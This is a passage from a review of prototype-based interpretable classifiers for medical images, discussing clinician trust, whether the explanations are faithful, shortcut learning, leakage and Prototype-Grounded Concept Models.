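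Nicolson and colleagues suggest that trust may have been lower because the prototypes did not match how clinicians judge fetal age by eye. Some participants did find the prototypes confusing. Naming the prototypes could help by showing sonographers which feature to compare, but the study did not test this.

A larger study on breast ultrasound was more encouraging. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound*, restricted their prototypes to biopsied masses whose BI-RADS category clearly suggested a benign or malignant diagnosis. Nine radiologists judged 120 masses, half of them malignant. With the system's help, junior radiologists tended to make better decisions and senior ones became more confident. But the system provided an overall cancer risk as well as the contributions of its prototypes, so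 any improvement could have come from the risk estimate. The prototypes also represent benign or malignant masses, not named findings such as a spiculated margin.

How a system explains its advice can also affect the diagnosis. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) studied 220 physicians reading chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that radiologists in this study were more accurate and more receptive to the advice when the explanation pointed to features of the X-ray they were reading than when it was based on prototypes. Prinster and colleagues found that the type of explanation affected performance and trust even when the physicians were unaware of it. This is a reason to measure doctors' decisions instead of relying on what they say about an explanation.

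None of these studies isolates the effect of clinical text. The names in Proto-Caps come from expert ratings, and the radiologists never saw the same prototypes with and without names. Studies of text in other settings have mixed results. In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, physicians preferred a box on the image with a written report to the other explanations they saw, but half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. *llm reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists received written advice from language models. Step-by-step reasoning helped them most, while a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors are used to, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

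To measure what the text adds, researchers could show doctors the same predictions and prototypes, but give descriptions to only some of them. The cases should include enough wrong predictions to measure the effect of the text on those as well as on correct ones. If a description such as "irregular, asymmetric border" only makes a match more convincing, doctors who see it will do better when the system is right and worse when it is wrong, as the radiologists did with Proto-Caps. If the description gives them something to check, they should also reject more of the wrong predictions.

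## Whether the explanations are faithful

A dermatologist who reads "irregular, asymmetric border" beside a photograph of a mole can check whether the phrase fits the mole, but she can't tell whether the system used the border to classify it. The explanation could look the same if the score depended on a ruler at the edge of the photograph.

An explanation such as "melanoma, because this region matches an irregular border" is faithful only if all of the following are true:

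- The displayed region produced the prototype's score.
- The prototype responds to the finding that its description names.
- The score affected the diagnosis.

Any of these can be false while the others are true, and each needs a different experiment to test it. The measure that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues call comparison-set faithfulness tests none of them, because it compares a written report with statements from a separate model.

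### A prototype that recognises the hospital

In *Demonstrating The Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-ray Image-based Diagnostics*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2022) trained ProtoPNet to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems, varying the share of pneumonia images that came from each. In the two most extreme versions, one system supplied all the pneumonia images and the other supplied all the images without pneumonia. These classifiers were almost 100 per cent accurate on test images that followed the same pattern and close to 0 per cent accurate on images that reversed it. When both systems supplied equal shares of each group, accuracy was 50 per cent, because the classifiers had learned to recognise the hospital system an image came from.

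Heatmaps showed that, in a version with a 90 to 10 split, one prototype for "no pneumonia" responded to several kinds of text printed on one hospital system's films. Prototypes began to pick up such text even with a 60 to 40 split.

The team also tested the heatmaps. They replaced the half of the pixels that a prototype's heatmap marked as least important with random values, then measured how far the prototype's similarity score fell. The score fell by 12 to 13 per cent on average in the two classifiers that recognised only the hospital, and by 53 per cent in the classifier trained on equal shares from both systems. The comparison is rough because the test images differed between the classifiers, but it suggests that the heatmaps were most accurate for the worst classifiers. One possible reason is that printed text is compact and easy to outline, while pneumonia can spread over much of a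 lung.

If a developer had named the "no pneumonia" prototype "clear lungs", only the name would be wrong. The displayed region, a line of text, would still have produced most of the score, and the score would still have affected the diagnosis, because ProtoPNet classifies an image only through its prototype scores. Someone who tested only the heatmap and the arithmetic would therefore approve the explanation.

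*MedCORE* could fail in the opposite way. Its prototypes are used only during training, so they could have accurate names and still have no effect on a diagnosis.

### Whether the displayed region produced the score

Each cell of ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 grid appears to represent a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but the vector in that cell depends on much more of the image. Each layer of a convolutional network computes its values from small neighbourhoods in the layer below, and the neighbourhoods add up. Let $r_\ell$ be the width of the image area that can influence one value in layer $\ell$. Then

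$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + (k_\ell - 1)\, d_{\ell-1}$$

where $k_\ell$ is the width of the layer's filter and $d_{\ell-1}$ is the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring values in the layer below. In ResNet-50, the encoder that GRAPE uses, the first filter is 7 pixels wide. A pooling layer extends this to 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels, and the next filter of width 3 extends it to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19. By the last layer, the area is more than 400 pixels wide, nearly twice the width of the image. This area is called the receptive field. MedCORE's image encoder is a vision transformer, which lets all patches exchange information in every layer.

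Le and colleagues warn that a displayed patch may depend on pixels outside its box. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually have the most influence, so the patch isn't arbitrary. But a prototype named "effusion" could highlight the base of a lung while part of its score comes from a chest tube higher up.

Researchers can check this by changing the image. In a removal test, they replace the pixels in the displayed region $R$ and see how much the prototype's score falls. In an insertion test, they put only the region into an otherwise blank or blurred image and see how much of the score returns:

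$$\text{removal} = \frac{s(x) - s(x_{\text{without } R})}{s(x)}, \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{s(x_{\text{only } R})}{s(x)}$$

Suppose an effusion prototype scores 0.80 on an X-ray. If removing the highlighted region lowers the score to 0.20, and keeping only that region gives 0.75, then the score falls by 75 per cent on removal and reaches 94 per cent of the original on insertion, so the region accounts for most of the match. If the score is instead 0.70 without the region and 0.30 with only the region, most of the match depends on something else in the image. Some tests remove pixels gradually, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and a faster fall in the score indicates a better heatmap.

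Tests that cover part of an image can mislead in two ways. First, most prototype classifiers keep only the highest value in a similarity map. If a patient has an effusion on both sides and the researcher covers the left one, the right one may keep the score high, even though the left one produced the original score. It therefore helps to track the similarity at the original position as well as the maximum. Second, the replacement pixels can themselves affect the network, because a grey square on an X-ray is unlike anything in the training data. Covering a random region of the same size shows how much of the change comes from covering pixels at all.

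Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) used a gentler test in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. On bird photographs, they drew a box around the top 5 per cent of pixels in a prototype's heatmap and added weak random noise to everything outside it. If the box contained everything relevant, the prototype's score and the position of its best match should have stayed nearly the same.

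The heatmaps were most reliable for PIP-Net, a classifier trained to assign two altered views of the same patch to the same prototype. For ProtoPNet, the position of the best match varied more, and Schlinge and colleagues conclude that its prototypes depend on broader regions than the heatmaps show. A third system, ProtoPool, did even worse. The experiment used no medical images, and the classifiers were less accurate than in their original papers. But the encoder was a ResNet-50 with a 7 by 7 grid, as in GRAPE, which is a reason to expect the same problem in GRAPE.

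Better heatmaps might solve part of this problem. Prototypical relevance propagation traces the similarity score back through the network's layers to the pixels, instead of enlarging the similarity map. For the balanced pneumonia classifier, Gautam and colleagues found that this method reduced the drop in similarity only from 53 to 48 per cent, so both heatmaps left out many pixels that affected the score.

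A more thorough remedy is to change the encoder so that each patch vector depends only on a small patch of the image. Le and colleagues recommend such strictly local features for faithful explanations. Pixels outside the patch then can't affect the match, so nobody has to trust a heatmap to show where the evidence is. A prototype can still learn the wrong thing, such as a printed hospital marker, which fits easily inside a small patch. Strictly local features also make some clinical findings hard to represent. A small patch can show a notch in the border of a mole, but not that the mole's two halves differ or that a heart is too wide for the chest.

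### Whether the prototype responds to the named finding

Medical images contain many features that accompany a disease without being a sign of it, and a classifier that relies on such a feature has learned a shortcut. Le and colleagues mention text markers, image edges and the coloured patches in some skin photographs.

Training on equal shares of data from both hospital systems removes only some shortcuts. Gautam and colleagues found that the pneumonia classifier trained this way still had prototypes that responded to chest tubes. Doctors often insert these tubes to treat a pneumothorax, so a tube is evidence of that condition. One "no pneumonia" prototype responded to a tube, so the classifier rated pneumonia as more likely when there was no tube.

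Clinical text does not by itself make the explanations faithful. If most training images labelled "pneumothorax" contain a chest tube, a system can learn a prototype of the tube and attach a correct description of a pneumothorax to it. In GRAPE, the alignment loss could be as low for this prototype as for a correct one, because that loss can be independent of the description's wording.

Comparing the prototype's scores on images with and without the finding is a natural check, but the comparison has to separate the finding from whatever accompanies it. These invented scores for a "pneumothorax" prototype show why:

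| | No chest tube | Chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The tube raises the score by 0.45 and the pneumothorax raises it by only 0.05, so the prototype responds mainly to the tube. If 80 per cent of patients with a pneumothorax have a tube, compared with 5 per cent of those without, the average score is 0.66 for the first group and 0.27 for the second. A developer who looked only at these averages would conclude that the prototype detects pneumothorax very well.

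Researchers can also add a known shortcut, as Huang and colleagues did with the green dot. Le and colleagues suggest counting how often prototypes respond to such a marker and measuring accuracy after removing it.

#### Matches that people do not see

A prototype's name may also be wrong because no short phrase could describe everything the prototype covers. Schlinge and colleagues measured how consistently each prototype covered the same part of a bird and found low consistency in all three systems. A prototype often seemed to represent one clear idea, such as a wing, in a single photograph, but usually covered several across the test set. A phrase chosen from one or two crops would then fit only some of the images.

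A network's measure of similarity can also differ from a person's. Elhadri and colleagues describe a bird classifier that gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to matches that may look quite different to a person. They also report that prototype classifiers for medical images often learn many irrelevant prototypes and few that consistently represent one part.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested an extreme case of this mismatch by giving a bird classifier prototypes from photographs of cars. With the best of three encoders, the classifier identified 85.7 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2 per cent with bird prototypes. With the smallest encoder, car prototypes reduced accuracy more, from 84.5 to 77.8 per cent. One correct prediction relied most on the similarity between an auklet's eye and a car headlight.

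A likely reason is that the prototypes work as landmarks. Distances from enough landmarks identify a position, whatever the landmarks are. With 2,000 prototypes, the similarity scores carry a lot of information about a patch even if the prototypes show something unrelated, and the task head can learn which combinations of scores belong to which species.

In this classifier, the resemblance between the bird's eye and a headlight contributed to the prediction. The explanation is therefore faithful to the calculation, but it doesn't help the user understand what the bird's eye looks like. High accuracy can't show that prototypes are meaningful or that their names are correct.

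#### Expert annotations and shuffled descriptions

Expert annotations provide a more direct test. If radiologists have drawn boxes around effusions, a developer can check whether the "effusion" prototype responds inside them. Le and colleagues point out that this kind of overlap, which the IAIA-BL study measured, shows that a prototype responds in the right place but not that it has the right clinical meaning.

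Khanbayov and colleagues ran such a test on text-aligned prototypes, using the pointing game on TBX11K. GRAPE's scores with text were only slightly above chance, which is very weak evidence that its tuberculosis prototypes respond to the lesions.

But a low score in this test could mean either that the prototypes respond to the wrong thing, or that they respond to the lesion while the map peaks elsewhere, which can happen when each cell in the map draws on most of the image. Blanking out the expert's box would help to separate these cases. If this lowered the prototype's score much more than blanking out a box of the same size elsewhere, the lesion mattered wherever the peak was.

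Another control, suggested earlier, is to retrain GRAPE with the descriptions shuffled between findings and measure what the prototypes respond to on new images. For example, the label "effusion" might be paired with the description of a nodule. If the prototypes for that label still responded to effusions as well as before, their meaning would come from the labels, and the text would add little beyond describing them. If they responded less well, the content of the correct description would have helped.

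Shuffling would be even more informative for MedCORE, which has no labels for its criteria. A developer could swap the phrases for a mole's border and colour, retrain with the same random seed, and compare the attention maps. If the maps swapped too, that would suggest that the text directs each query to a part of the image. If the maps stayed the same, the names would be arbitrary. The developer would need to repeat the test with several seeds, since the maps may vary between runs anyway.

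GRAPE's closest equivalent is the earlier comparison of text with random starting vectors, but that comparison tested added findings and kept the descriptions of the original ones.

#### Masks and pruning

Some developers try to prevent shortcuts during training by cropping each image to the relevant organ, or by penalising prototypes that respond outside a lesion mask, as IAIA-BL does. These measures work well against markers in the corner of the film, but they cannot determine which property inside the lesion a prototype responds to, and they take specialists' time. Le and colleagues consider it an open question whether report text or a few masks could replace detailed annotation.

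A mask also constrains less than it seems to if the encoder has a large receptive field. The penalty applies to where the prototype responds in the grid, but the vector at that position can still contain information from outside the mask. A prototype could respond in the middle of a breast mass partly because of a marker in the corner of the image. Combining masks with strictly local features would prevent this.

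Developers can also remove bad prototypes after training. In PIP-Net, they can set a prototype's weights in the task head to zero, so its score cannot affect any class. As described earlier, removing 14 of CSR's 1,400 prototypes greatly improved its localisation. Removal works only if the reviewer recognises the bad prototypes, and Elhadri and colleagues note that prototypes representing several things at once are hard for people to judge.

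Automatic pruning is less reliable. ProtoPNet includes a procedure meant to remove prototypes of the background. When Schlinge and colleagues applied it to bird images, it removed about 5 per cent of the prototypes, but the remaining ones overlapped with the background about as much as before, and accuracy fell from 70.2 to 69.1 per cent.

### Whether the score affected the diagnosis

Changing one prototype's score and recomputing the diagnosis, as described earlier, measures the effect of that prototype alone, while covering part of the image can change many prototype scores at once. If a radiologist covers an effusion and the diagnosis changes, the effusion mattered, but it could have acted through a prototype other than the one named in the explanation. To support the explanation, a developer has to show both that the region changed the named prototype's score and that this change altered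 the diagnosis.

An accurate explanation can also leave out part of the evidence. Le and colleagues report that in the fetal-age model from the study with ten clinicians, the four displayed prototypes account for about 80 per cent of the model's reasoning on average. This is a good result because the developers removed small weights to achieve it and measured what remained. Without such a figure, a user can't know whether the displayed prototypes or dozens of weaker matches decided the case.

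#### Evidence that an explanation can hide

Omissions are most worrying when someone deliberately trains them into the model. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Net on skin lesions and bone X-rays so that a small mark in the image usually reversed the diagnosis. In many examples, the displayed prototypes did not highlight the mark. Some explanations changed very little when the mark was added, and others showed seemingly convincing evidence for the wrong diagnosis. Reviewing the prototypes beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because the images that illustrate them did not contain the mark.

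Hiding the mark required control over the training, and the researchers trained the classifier specifically to do it, so the experiment doesn't show how often prototype explanations hide a shortcut by accident. But it does show that an explanation can fail to reveal the cause of a prediction even when the prototypes are part of the calculation. A removal test could expose the mark, because covering the rest of the image should not reverse the diagnosis if the displayed regions caused it. The test would require images that contain the mark.

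Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottleneck models to be safer because a user can compare a named finding with the image, but they did not test this. The argument makes sense for false findings, since a radiologist who reads "fracture" beside an intact bone will notice the error. It is weaker when the finding is real but the classifier did not use it. If the bone is fractured but the classifier relied on a mark in the corner of the image, the word "fracture" makes the misleading explanation more convincing.

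#### Scores that carry more than their names

A named score can also contain information unrelated to its name, a problem known as leakage. Suppose two moles score 0.80 and 0.90 for "irregular border". The borders are equally irregular, and the scores differ only because of the camera, which one clinic uses mainly for suspected melanomas. If the task head multiplies the score by 20 and subtracts 17, the results are −1 and 1, which correspond to melanoma probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. The user sees "irregular border" in both explanations, with no sign that the difference in probability comes from the camera.

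Changing the border score in this example would change the diagnosis, so the test described above would correctly show that the score matters. But it would not show why the two moles have different scores.

GRAPE's published results imply that its scores carry this kind of extra information. Its three findings on TBX11K are all forms of tuberculosis, which neither healthy patients nor patients with other illnesses have. If the scores expressed only whether those findings were present, the task head could not tell these two groups apart. Yet the version with text alignment and a nonlinear head had an average macro-F1 of 0.875 over three classes. Even with a perfect F1 of 1 for active tuberculosis, the other two classes must have averaged at least

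$$\frac{3 \times 0.875 - 1}{2} \approx 0.81$$

Guessing between two groups of equal size would give about 0.5, so the tuberculosis prototypes must also respond to something that distinguishes healthy lungs from lungs with other diseases. This could be a medically sensible feature, such as general cloudiness, or a shortcut. Either way, the user cannot tell what it is from the prototypes' names.

One test for leakage is to round every score to "present" or "absent" and retrain the task head. Another is to train the same head on expert labels for the findings. If the system's scores predict the disease much better than the experts' labels do, the scores probably contain information beyond the findings. Neither test is perfect, because a precise score can also carry legitimate information. A large effusion and a small one may suggest different diagnoses, and rounding removes that difference along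 with the effect of the camera.

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) addresses leakage by using yes-or-no scores. In the example of the two moles, both borders would count as irregular, so the camera could no longer change the diagnosis through the second decimal place. Rounding limits leakage but may not eliminate it, because five yes-or-no findings still have 32 combinations, and a network could score a borderline finding as present more often when it detects the specialist clinic's camera.

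### Prototype-Grounded Concept Models

Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck models score named findings but do not show what the network treats as an example of each one. A Prototype-Grounded Concept Model, introduced in April 2026, also shows these examples.

First, a segmentation model cuts the image into parts and masks everything else. The system then compares each part with its prototypes and turns the similarities into weights $q_j$ that sum to one. Each prototype has a list of probabilities, and $\pi_{jl}$ is the probability that an image part like prototype $j$ shows finding $l$. The system combines them as

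$$P(\text{finding } l) = \sum_j q_j\, \pi_{jl}$$

and rounds the result to yes or no. Finally, the task head predicts the class from these answers alone.

Suppose that, for one part of a chest X-ray, the system gives a weight of 0.7 to a prototype whose effusion probability is 0.95 and a weight of 0.3 to one whose probability is 0.10. The combined probability is 0.695, so the system reports an effusion.

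A user can view all the prototypes in a table that shows each one's picture beside its findings. If the picture beside "pneumothorax" shows a chest tube, the user can delete or relabel the prototype, and the correction applies to all future images. During training and prediction, the system recomputes each prototype's vector from its picture, so the vector can't hold information that is missing from the picture. Halfway through training, the system replaces each prototype with the closest part of a real image, which keeps the pictures realistic.

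To test the corrections, Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on images of coloured digits, some of which were wrongly labelled. Some of the model's prototypes then had the wrong digit attached. Deleting these prototypes raised digit-recognition accuracy from 92.9 to 96.9 per cent, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent.

This transparency reduced accuracy slightly on some datasets and more on others. The model classified 63.4 per cent of birds correctly, compared with 63.6 per cent for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. On photographs of celebrities, its accuracy on facial attributes was 78.5 per cent, compared with 81.3 per cent for the ordinary model.

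These models address several of the problems above. They mask the rest of the image, so pixels outside a part can't affect that part's features, even with a deep encoder. A reviewer can also see when a finding depends on an obvious shortcut. But the masking depends on accurate segmentation. In the bird photographs, the system treated the whole image as one part, so the masking excluded nothing.

A prototype image doesn't show which of its properties the network uses. If the image contains both an effusion and a chest tube, the match looks correct whichever of them produces it. To tell which, the user has to find other examples that contain only one of the two. Adding prototypes helps the system represent varied findings, but it also gives the user more matches to check.

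Colamonaco and colleagues tested their models on faces, birds, digits and simple geometric objects, not on medical images. Beaks and digits are easy to isolate in an image, but a hazy opacity in a lung has no clear edge, and asymmetry is a property of the whole mole. The models also need labels for the findings. A vision-language model could supply them, but a specialist would then have to find its mistakes in the table.

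### The four medical studies that tested faithfulness

Researchers rarely run any of these tests in medicine. In the survey by Le and colleagues, 26 core papers give explicit explanations (20 through image parts and 6 through whole cases), but only four test whether the explanations are faithful. The others show a few selected images, compare heatmaps with expert markings, or report scores for the prototypes themselves. For classification, the core set excludes preprint-only papers, so the count describes the more established literature.

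One of the four is the pneumonia study by Gautam and colleagues. The second, by Wei and colleagues, introduces MProtoNet, which classifies brain tumours on three-dimensional MRI scans. The third, by Djoumessi and colleagues, introduces Proto-BagNets. In the fourth, Nauta and colleagues apply PIP-Net to medical images and correct it. The survey describes their tests as follows:

| Study | What the team changed | What they measured |
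|---|---|---|
| Gautam and colleagues | Replaced the pixels that a heatmap marks as unimportant | The prototype's similarity score |
| Wei and colleagues | Removed the most important parts of the scan first | The prediction |
| Djoumessi and colleagues | Kept only the patches most similar to the prototypes | The prediction |
| Nauta and colleagues | Added artefacts to images and turned off prototypes | The prediction |

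These tests support different conclusions. Gautam and colleagues' test concerns the link between the region and the score, and the classifier that had learned the most about pneumonia did worst on it. If removing the important parts of a brain scan changes the prediction, as in Wei and colleagues' test, those parts mattered, but possibly through prototypes other than the ones displayed. Keeping only the best-matching patches tests whether they are enough for the prediction, but other patches might have been enough too. Turning off a prototype is the most direct test of its role in the diagnosis, and adding an artefact shows whether a particular shortcut affects the result.

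According to Le and colleagues, none of the four studies tests both whether a prototype depends on its displayed region and whether the prediction depends on the prototype. They also don't count any of the four as a test of clinical meaning, which is what a language-guided system adds.

A single experiment on GRAPE could cover much of this. For each expert box in TBX11K, a researcher could blank out the box and measure how far the finding's prototype scores fall, then pass only those changed scores to the task head and see whether the diagnosis changes. Blanking the region that GRAPE displays would show whether the map is accurate, and blanking a region of the same size elsewhere would show how much of the effect comes from damaging the image. Repeating the experiment after training with shuffled descriptions would show whether the text made any difference.
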